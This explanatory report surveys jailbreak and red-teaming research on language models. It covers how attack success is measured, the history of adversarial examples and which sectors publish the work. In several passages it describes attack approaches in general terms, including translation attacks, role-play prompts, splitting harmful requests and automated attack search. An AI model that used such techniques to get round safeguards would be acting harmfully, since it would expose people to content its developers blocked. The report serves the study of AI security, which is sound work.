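# Who does jailbreak and red-teaming research on language models: universities, companies and others since 2023

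## What is jailbreak research, and how do you assign a paper to a sector?

Jailbreak research studies how people get chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to produce content that the developers trained them to refuse, and how developers can prevent it. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, an older field in which researchers attack AI systems to learn where they fail. Universities, the companies that build the models, security firms, nonprofits and governments all do this work. Any claim about which of them does the most depends on what counts as a jailbreak and on how the person counting classifies a paper whose authors work in different sectors.

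### Refusals, jailbreaks and access

A developer builds a chat model in two broad stages. It first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, which leaves the network able to continue almost anything, including instructions for a crime. It then trains the network on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers. Some of those examples show refusals of harmful requests, so the model learns a tendency to refuse. The harmful knowledge is usually still in the network, and a request that looks unlike the ones in training may not trigger a refusal.

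A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for comparing attacks, define the task formally. Given a model LLM and a harmful goal G, the attacker has to find an input P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

P can be any string of text. JUDGE is whatever determines whether the model's answer fulfils the goal, such as a person, a list of phrases or another language model. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works across many forbidden requests.

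Red-teaming means searching a system for harmful or forbidden behaviour to find its weaknesses. Jailbreaking is one way to do it, but a red team might also check whether a model repeats copyrighted text from its training data.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Black-box access allows only sending inputs and reading outputs, as an ordinary customer does. Some attacks fall in between, and the JailbreakBench leaderboard has a separate label for those that need the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words.

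Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware has white-box access. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the developer also can no longer fix every copy. Researchers can still test such a model without using its weights. The benchmark, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models entirely through their prompts.

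Many products also include a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. An early example is Llama Guard, a Llama language model further trained for this task. An outside researcher (anyone studying a model who isn't on its developer's staff) may therefore be attacking a model and its filters together, without knowing which of them blocked a given attempt.

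### Attack success rates

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempted forbidden requests that it gets the model to answer, as scored by a stated judge. The rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack, which works by translation, had a success rate of 96.0% when any answer without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success. When a language model graded the answers on how specific and convincing they were, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers then read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but isn't what the attacker asked for either.

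Some judges are better than others. Chao's group had three experts label a set of model answers, and the experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Across 300 cases, phrase matching agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, while the best language-model judge agreed with them 90.7% of the time.

The same attack can also score higher with more tries, because researchers often count a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try would then reach about 60% over 90 tries.

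For this reason, two published rates are often not comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They draw an analogy to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept that in medicine, but they find similar mismatches in well-cited jailbreak papers.

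Knowing how often a model gives unsafe answers without a jailbreak also helps in judging an attack. Maple and colleagues sent each harmful request both plainly and as a jailbreak. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the second figure alone would make the attacks look much more effective than they were.

### Five sectors

The employers behind this research fall into five sectors.

- Universities, such as ETH Zurich or the University of Pennsylvania.
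- Frontier developers, meaning companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.
- Other companies, from Cisco and Nvidia down to start-ups that sell red-teaming or safeguard software.
- Nonprofits and fellowship programmes. MLCommons is one of the nonprofits. MATS, which pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, is a fellowship programme.
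- Government institutes, such as the US standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute.

Government counts as a sector because some government institutes now publish research much as university groups do. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at that year's NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, on topics including safeguards against misuse.

Some groups could go in more than one sector. Microsoft trains its own models, but it fits better among the other companies if the frontier group is to stay small. The Anthropic Fellows programme is harder to place because it is a fellowship run by a frontier developer. Counting it under nonprofits would understate the developers' activity.

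Most existing counts use fewer sectors. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, had a language model sort AI preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review) into academic, industry, mixed and unknown. When the listed affiliations didn't identify the sector, the model used email addresses. Its instructions for that step were to count .gov addresses and national laboratories as academic and to leave unclear .org addresses as unknown. A NIST scientist could therefore be counted as an academic, and a small nonprofit could be left in the unknown group. That group held 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025, more than a third.

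### Three ways to count

Suppose the sectors are settled. A paper with authors in two of them still needs a rule, and there are three common ones.

An any-author count credits a paper to every sector that employs at least one of its authors. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses this rule when it reports the percentage of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author. The rule is easy to apply, but the sector shares add up to more than 100%, and a paper by a dozen academics and one company employee counts for industry. The paper by Chao and colleagues comes close to this, with eleven authors at universities and one at Sony AI. The MLCommons benchmark paper counts for all five sectors because its authors include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, the University of Warwick, MLCommons itself and Argonne National Laboratory, which the US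 government owns.

A lead-author count credits the whole paper to the employer of the leading author or team. It can differ widely from an any-author count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post from the AI Safety Research Tracker project, reports both counts for safety papers at three large conferences. Google DeepMind has 42 papers under the lead-author rule and 107 under the any-author rule. Deciding who led a paper can also bias the count. The project acknowledges that its classifier was laxer with non-corporate organisations. It sometimes credited Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored, but didn't do the same for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

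A fractional count splits each paper equally among its authors and credits each author's share to their employer's sector. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks and terminology, has six authors. Three worked at government institutes, two at Cisco and one at Northeastern University, so government gets half of the paper, other companies a third and universities a sixth. The main advantage of this method is that the shares always add up to one paper.

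Fractional counting gives each author an equal share of the credit, but authors rarely do equal shares of the work. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analysed 46,910 statements by applicants to two Canadian fellowship schemes about how much of the work on each publication had been their own. People overrate their own part, so the claims added up to well over 100%. After the researchers scaled them down, the shares for a three-author paper were roughly 50%, 26% and 24%, in the order of the names. The data cover many sciences, not machine learning in particular. Still, if the pattern holds here, a fractional count gives too little credit to the first author's employer, which is a university when the first author is a doctoral student.

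### One paper, two versions

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that research on attacks and defences became harder when it turned to language models. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and then in a version for ICML 2026, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Two of the four authors changed employer between the two versions.

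| | Preprint, February 2025 | ICML 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| At ETH Zurich | Rando, Zhang, Tramèr | Zhang, Tramèr |
| At a frontier developer | Carlini (Google DeepMind) | Rando, Carlini (Anthropic) |
| Any-author count | Universities and frontier developers | Universities and frontier developers |
| Lead-author count, by first name | Universities | Frontier developers |
| Fractional count | ¾ universities, ¼ frontier developers | ½ universities, ½ frontier developers |

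Whether the paper changed sector depends on the counting rule. Counted by first author, it moved from universities to industry. The fractional count shifted by a quarter of a paper. The any-author count did not change, although a count by company would move the paper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

Even the lead-author result is less certain than it appears in the table, because Rando and Zhang share first authorship. Both were at ETH Zurich in the preprint, so this made no difference there. In the ICML version, one is at Anthropic and the other at ETH Zurich, so the paper counts as industry only because of the order of their names. That version still gives ETH contact addresses, so sorting by email domain would make it a university paper.

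Affiliations can also change without anyone changing jobs. NIST replaced the file of the guide by Vassilev and colleagues within weeks of publication, partly to update affiliations after companies were acquired and institutions were renamed.

The affiliations on the earliest public version are probably the better guide to who did the work. None of the four authors listed Anthropic in February 2025, when the argument was already public. Later affiliations are better evidence of where people with these skills have gone.

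### Work that never becomes a paper

All three rules classify papers, but a good deal of jailbreak and red-teaming work is never written up as a paper. A developer's staff may test a model for weeks before release and report the results only to colleagues. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and those reports go to the company rather than to a journal. Developers publish some of their testing in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested. System cards can be long and detailed, but developers don't normally submit them to conferences, so a count of conference papers misses them.

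The tracker project warns that its figures leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it considers a large part of safety work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes blog posts, but it relies on public information and, by its own account, mostly captures work that could become a paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers AI research in general, notes that the number of publications doesn't measure their quality.

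Companies probably leave more of their work unpublished than universities do. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so university groups eventually publish most of what they find. A frontier developer can fix a weakness without telling anyone, and a security start-up may report its findings only to a client. Universities' share of the papers is therefore probably larger than their share of the work, though nobody can say by how much without seeing the companies' internal records.

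## How did robustness research change when chat models became the target?

For about a decade before chat models, research on adversarial robustness was largely about image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "horse" or "truck". Researchers could state the problem in one line, and a university group could train, attack and defend a model on its own computers. Jailbreaking has no such one-line definition for the strongest chat models, and a university group can't do all three with these models on its own computers.

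### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. They always found one, usually too small for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one batch, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it classified none of the adversarial versions correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

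A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a much faster attack. A classifier adds up evidence from many pixels, so if an attacker nudges every pixel slightly towards the wrong answer, the nudges add up to a large change in the output. The attack is fast because a single gradient calculation shows which way to nudge all the pixels. This speed also made adversarial training practical, a defence in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

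Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. The attacker's half, with the limit that researchers commonly use, is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and δ is the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move each one by at most 8 steps. The defender then picks the classifier's parameters, θ, to keep the worst-case loss low on average:

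minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ ]

The limit on δ is a rough substitute for requiring that the picture still look the same to a person. It also makes success easy to measure, because a researcher can attack a set of test images and count how many the classifier still gets right. Mądry's group did this with CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their classifier got 87.3% of the images right without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

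They also checked whether a better attack was likely to exist by running theirs from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. It reached nearly the same loss every time. This doesn't rule out a better attack, but it suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do about as well. Researchers therefore had a standard automated test for new defences.

### An open field, but never a purely academic one

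Before chat models, almost any laboratory could study the robustness of image classifiers. The images were public, and researchers who trained their own classifier had white-box access to it. Training also became much faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes that got 45% of images right when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An earlier method had needed ten hours to reach the same accuracy.

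University groups worked on both attack and defence. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel at Penn State had helped to develop defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the graded confidence scores of a first. It appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, their paper *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also stopped Google's fast attack. Within weeks, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported adversarial examples for 100% of the images tried on networks with this defence. Carlini and Wagner, who were at Berkeley, used public datasets and released their code, so other groups could check the result and use the attacks on new defences.

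Companies were there from the start, though. These are the authors' employers on four of the papers that shaped the field:

| Paper | At universities | At companies |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | 2 at New York University, 1 at Montreal | 3 at Google |
| (same paper, joint affiliation) | 1 at both New York University and Facebook | |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | None | 3 at Google |
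| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | 2 at Berkeley | None |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 5 at MIT | None |

On a fractional count, universities account for two and a half of the four papers and companies for one and a half, if the author with two employers counts half for each. Four famous papers aren't a representative sample, but they show that the older field was never purely academic. Ian Goodfellow was at Montreal for the first paper and at Google for the second, and the MIT group thanked Google for fellowships and the US National Science Foundation for grants.

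No image classifier yet reliably withstands attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of such attacks, three points above the previous record. They trained on 300 million synthetic images, so setting a record now took a lot of computing. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy to about 90% at most. They estimated that people would also score around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

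Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classified 82–94% of these images correctly, whereas the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of them right.

### Company red-teaming before ChatGPT

Frontier developers were publishing red-team studies of language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to test another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. All nine authors worked at DeepMind, and Ethan Perez was also at New York University.

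In this method, a language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 3.7% produced an offensive answer, giving the researchers 18,444 failures to study without writing the questions by hand. They then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers more often. One version succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to repeat one theme that worked, which shows that a high success rate can come from a single weakness.

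This was red-teaming, but most of it wasn't jailbreaking as researchers now use the term. The chatbot had instructions on how to behave but no training to refuse, and many of the questions were harmless. The approach didn't require the chatbot's gradients, so a university could have used it on any chatbot it could send questions to.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. The researchers compared four types of model, each at three sizes up to 52 billion parameters. In three of the types, larger models were about as easy to attack as smaller ones. The fourth type, which Anthropic had trained on people's ratings to be helpful and harmless, became harder to attack as it grew. One of the other three, which generated 16 answers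 and showed only the least harmful ones, was the hardest to attack overall, but often because it gave evasive answers.

In this study, as in jailbreak research today, it was hard to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Anthropic didn't define "harmful" and left the workers to judge for themselves. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, they and the original workers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. Some answers also needed expert knowledge to judge, because a crowdworker can't easily tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work.

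Most workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 at those rates. A university could have raised that much, but few universities could have trained the largest chatbot.

Anthropic released the attack data, although Ganguli's group wrote that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings, which can be embarrassing or sensitive. The dataset lacked some successful types of attack that staff had found in informal tests, including some that asked the model to play a malevolent character.

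### Why jailbreaks are harder to study

In their ICML paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones. Jailbreaks are one of their main examples.

Whether a chat model's answer is harmful depends on the context and on who is judging, whereas an image classifier that calls a horse a truck is clearly wrong. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

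Wan's group also tested whether the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. They gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3, two open-weight models from Meta, under an automated attack. Wan labelled the answers by hand and found little difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under one judge, with a rate of 1.9% against 4.4%, but less safe under another, with 7.7% against 3.5%. Only the second judge's difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

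All eight judges still gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and all ranked a much stronger attack far above this one. A different judge would probably also find large differences between attacks, but might not find differences of a few percentage points.

Jailbreaks also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Image researchers need a limit because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. A developer wants its chat model never to give certain instructions, whatever the user types, so every possible input is a potential attack. That includes trivial ones, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied, which reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because anyone can ruin one by training it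 badly.

The problem is harder to solve partly because attacks are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can use the gradient to improve an image through tiny changes to its pixels, but words can't change by tiny amounts, and a computer can't calculate a loss for "be harmful". So researchers search for inputs that make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. According to Rando's group, this works little better than random search, and skilled people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do.

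In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from MATS, Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen reported that AI agents had written attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones on open-weight models. The agents had white-box access, so the result is weaker evidence about closed models.

Weak attacks are also bad for defenders. Adversarial training on images works by finding something close to the worst permitted attack and training the model against it. With chat models, developers mostly train against attacks they already know about or add filters, so they can't say how well the model will withstand an attack that nobody has tried.

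All of these problems affect evaluation, which also has some of its own. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would also look perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure whether it is still useful, and no single test does that for a general-purpose system. Developers also often update closed models without saying so, and an outside researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may unknowingly be testing a different model.

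### Is the field at least working on the right problem?

One of several opposing views in the same paper is that research looks messier because it finally deals with real security problems. Researchers could define neat versions of jailbreaking, for instance by letting the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix, but most have chosen not to.

The history of image attacks gives some support to the view that adversarial examples were a precise problem, and so convenient for researchers, but not an urgent one. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that the 2013 paper on adversarial examples has over 18,000 citations, yet they know of no documented case in which a malicious actor used a gradient-based adversarial example to cause harm in a working product. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a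 mask.

Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly. They ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant to improve security or scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems where researchers can tell whether they are making progress.

Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chat model only has to avoid certain content altogether, while an image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others. Prevention is still difficult because the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions.

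Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks than older ones, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks. Anthropic's 2022 results are consistent with both points. Its harmlessness training made larger models harder to attack on average, but even the safest types of model still gave some clearly harmful answers. How much the remaining failures matter depends on what the model can help someone do. A rare successful attack is much more serious if it produces a working plan for a weapon than if it produces an insult.

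Layered safeguards may also be enough in practice. A developer can combine a trained model with safeguard classifiers and keep the details secret, so an attacker has to get past several obstacles without knowing what they are. The paper agrees that this protects users, but objects that secrecy also stops outside researchers from testing the system properly, which has left serious flaws in place in other areas of security. A company that wants to reduce harmful answers soon still has good reason to use such safeguards, though they are much weaker grounds for telling the public that a model is secure.

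### Which changes favour the owner of the model?

Developers have the clearest advantage over outside researchers when the model is closed. They know which version they are testing, can switch a filter off to see what effect it has, and can run an old attack on both the old model and the new one, while outside researchers usually can't do any of this.

Developers have an even greater advantage in defence. In Mądry's formula, the defender changes the model's parameters, which took six minutes for a small image classifier. Only the developer can do this to a closed chat model, and training a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Outside researchers can build defences for smaller open-weight models, but they need a developer's cooperation to test those defences on its best model.

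Attackers can try any input on a chat model, which helps them wherever they work. Someone with an ordinary account can find a jailbreak that the developer's staff missed, while the developer has to guard against all of them. Because automated search is weak, white-box access is also less valuable than it was for image classifiers, so developers have less of an advantage over everyone else. That advantage could grow again if AI agents keep improving the search. Developers could then run the best white-box attacks on their own closed models, while outside researchers could run them only on open-weight ones.

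Because harm is vaguely defined, developers and outside researchers each have an advantage and a drawback in judging a model's answers. A developer writes its own usage policy, so it has the final say on whether an answer broke the rules, but it also has a commercial interest in finding few violations. Outside researchers can set a stricter standard, but the developer can reply that they measured something it never promised to prevent.

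## What share of the papers comes from universities and from companies?

Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreak or red-teaming papers by sector, so the shares here are rough estimates based on counts of related work, including safety datasets, safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences and AI preprints in general. Universities and nonprofits probably lead between two-thirds and four-fifths of jailbreak papers. A third to a half of the papers probably have at least one author at a company, and about a tenth have one at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

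### How many papers are there?

About a quarter of the AI safety papers at the machine learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are about adversarial robustness or red-teaming. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety and gave each of these a single topic from a list of 17. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers and red-teaming has 286. Another 199 are about safeguards, and some of those presumably deal with jailbreaks too.

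Some of the robustness papers may be about image classifiers. But at least 470 of the 584 papers on robustness and red-teaming date from 2023 or later, because the three conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind before then. The count also excludes any jailbreak paper that the model classified under another topic, such as alignment training.

Most of this research is recent. The conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Several of the counts below stop at the end of 2024, so they leave out about three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences.

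The study closest in topic is *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026). Singh and Gupta searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers on language models that mention terms such as "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). After removing duplicates, they had 410 papers by 1,493 authors, nearly all from 2023 or later. Their research questions cover growth, publication venues, citations and topics, but not the authors' employers.

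Even with employers added, the sample would be a poor basis for estimating each sector's share. It leaves out company white papers and papers that exist only as preprints, and only 10 of the 410 papers come from NeurIPS. The search terms also bring in work on privacy, such as finding out whether a model's training data included a particular record.

### Universities, companies and both

The best published figures by sector are for datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 69 came entirely from universities and nonprofits, 30 came entirely from companies, and 45 had authors from both. Counting the joint datasets, universities and nonprofits took part in 79% and companies in 52%.

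Safety here includes social bias, toxic language and moral values as well as harmful requests. Röttger's group found 13 datasets, all published since August 2023, that were designed to get unsafe answers out of models trained to behave safely. They didn't report sectors for these 13 separately, and the shares would mean little with so few datasets.

The way they found the datasets could also affect the result. They started with 44 they knew of, added 51 that people suggested after they advertised the list on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references. This would tend to favour datasets that other researchers already use or discuss. The list also covers only data that anyone can download, so it leaves out companies' private collections of test prompts.

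Maganur and Kejriwal's study of preprints gives a baseline for AI research in general. Among the 28,370 preprints from 2025 that their language model could assign to a sector, 18,335 had only academic authors, 2,594 had only industry authors and 7,441 had both. The model left a large group of papers as unknown, so the researchers read 50 of these from each year. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic, 30% were mixed and 8% came from industry. The last column below applies those percentages to all the unknown papers from that year.

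| | Safety datasets, 2018–2024 | AI preprints, 2025, sector known | AI preprints, 2025, unknowns estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 144 | 28,370 | 44,832 |
| No company authors | 48% | 65% | 64% |
| Authors from both | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| Only company authors | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| At least one company author | 52% | 35% | 36% |

The percentages are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly. The unknown papers make little difference because they resemble the others. But the sample of 50 is small, so the 62% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty falls to about 5 points when the unknown papers are combined with the rest. The language model also made some mistakes. In a test, it agreed with a person on 93 of 100 papers.

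Companies have a noticeably larger part in safety datasets than in AI preprints. One possible reason is that a company selling a chat model needs safety tests for it, whereas much AI research is not tied to a product. Some datasets also require paid workers to write or rate conversations, as Anthropic's collection of red-team attacks did, but this probably explains only a little of the difference. People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand, and most of those people were the authors.

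Universities seem to have kept their share of AI research since chat models arrived. Among preprints with a known sector, 62% had only academic authors in 2021, and 65% did in 2025. The industry-only share stayed at about 9%. Universities may even have become more prominent in language model research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by the number of language model papers they published at computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon led in the early years. By 2024, the leaders included Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Nanyang Technological University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

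A ranking of institutions is weak evidence about sectors, though. Google could publish more than any single university while universities together published most of the papers. Röttger's group found that dataset authors came from 156 organisations, 101 of which contributed to only one dataset each. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, contributed to 15 each, and Meta led the companies with 13. Much of the universities' output therefore comes from places that don't appear on lists of leading institutions.

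### How much comes from the frontier developers?

The companies include Microsoft, Alibaba and many start-ups. The tracker project has separate figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but they cover all safety research, not only jailbreak and red-teaming work. The project searched the full text of nearly all the 2,328 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name appeared as an author's employer, in an acknowledgment or only in passing.

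Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies account for at most 232 papers, or about 10% of the total, and fewer if some papers have authors at more than one of them. The project estimates that it missed around a tenth of all affiliations, which would raise the maximum to about 11%.

The lead-author figures are much lower. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its papers. In the other 65, its staff mentored or co-wrote work that someone else led. The project also counts fellowship programmes as hosts even when a paper mentions them only in its acknowledgments, so it can credit a paper by a MATS fellow with a DeepMind mentor to MATS.

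Only MATS and Mila led more papers than Google DeepMind, which led 42, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't have led more than that each. The three developers together led at most 126 papers, or about 5.5%. The post doesn't break organisations down by topic, so these figures can't show whether the developers do a larger or smaller share of jailbreak research than of other safety research.

The same analysis found that in 2026, organisations and funders on the list wrote or funded only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the project could retrieve. These figures don't separate universities from companies. The 150 would include a Berkeley paper with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that is on the list. The other 804 would include a paper from a company that isn't on the list.

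The share is low mainly because researchers with no connection to the listed specialist organisations and funders have increased their output faster than connected researchers have. In 2019, five of only nine safety papers were connected to these organisations and funders, which have supported more papers since then. The method also misses some connections because it covers only affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments. If it missed 10% of the connected papers, the true number for 2026 would be about 167 instead of 150, which wouldn't change the share much.

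A proper count of jailbreak papers by sector wouldn't be very hard to make. The project has published its full list of safety papers, with a topic and link for each. Someone could read the first page of each of the 584 papers on robustness and red-teaming and record where the authors worked.

Large companies account for an even smaller share when the count includes journals and smaller conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 that had an author in China. These were 27% of the total, which implies a total of about 33,000. The ten most active companies had 836 articles between them, or at most 2.5%. Microsoft had the most of any company, with 140, compared with 545 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

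That 2.5% is too low to use as the company share of jailbreak papers. It leaves out companies below the top ten, some articles have no recorded affiliation, and many are about image classifiers or other systems that aren't chat models. Comparing it with the equivalent figure for safety research is more useful, since both have similar gaps. ETO's *AI safety* implies about 56,000 articles over the same years, of which the ten most active companies had 1,787, or about 3%. This suggests large companies are no more prominent in adversarial research than in safety research generally, and perhaps slightly less.

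### Why companies look more important in some studies

The company share is much higher in a comparison of leading institutions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They collected research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability.

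They found 383 such papers from the companies and 795 from the universities, so the companies had 32.5% of the 1,178 papers. If credit for each paper is split among its authors, the companies had 255 papers and the universities 438, which raises the companies' share to 36.8%.

The fractional share is higher because the companies wrote more of their papers in-house. They kept 67% of the credit for papers with at least one of their authors, while the universities kept 55%. The rest went to co-authors elsewhere, including some at institutions outside the study. In the tracker's figures, by contrast, Google DeepMind often appears as a junior partner. The samples differ, however. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, most of which probably have few outside authors.

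The first of these percentages also isn't quite an ordinary any-author count, because the two groups' papers add up to exactly the total of 1,178 instead of exceeding it. The researchers kept one record for each combination of paper and institution, so the total may count some joint papers more than once. This probably has only a small effect, because they report surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups.

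The totals for generative AI have a larger discrepancy. One table lists 6,104 papers from the universities and 2,157 from the companies, a total of 8,261, but the study reports 9,439. The difference is exactly the 1,178 safety papers, so the rows labelled as all generative AI research evidently leave them out. Adding the safety papers also makes the fractional totals agree. The companies then have 30% of all the generative AI papers on a fractional count, compared with 37% of the safety papers. They devoted about 17% of their papers to safety and reliability, and the universities about 12%.

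Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole field, because the researchers chose which institutions to compare. If they had added six more universities that together published as many safety papers as the first six, the company share would have fallen from 37% to about 23%. All six universities in the sample are American, whereas in ETO's data, nine of the ten research organisations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are in China and the tenth is in Singapore. The sample also leaves out security firms and most other companies.

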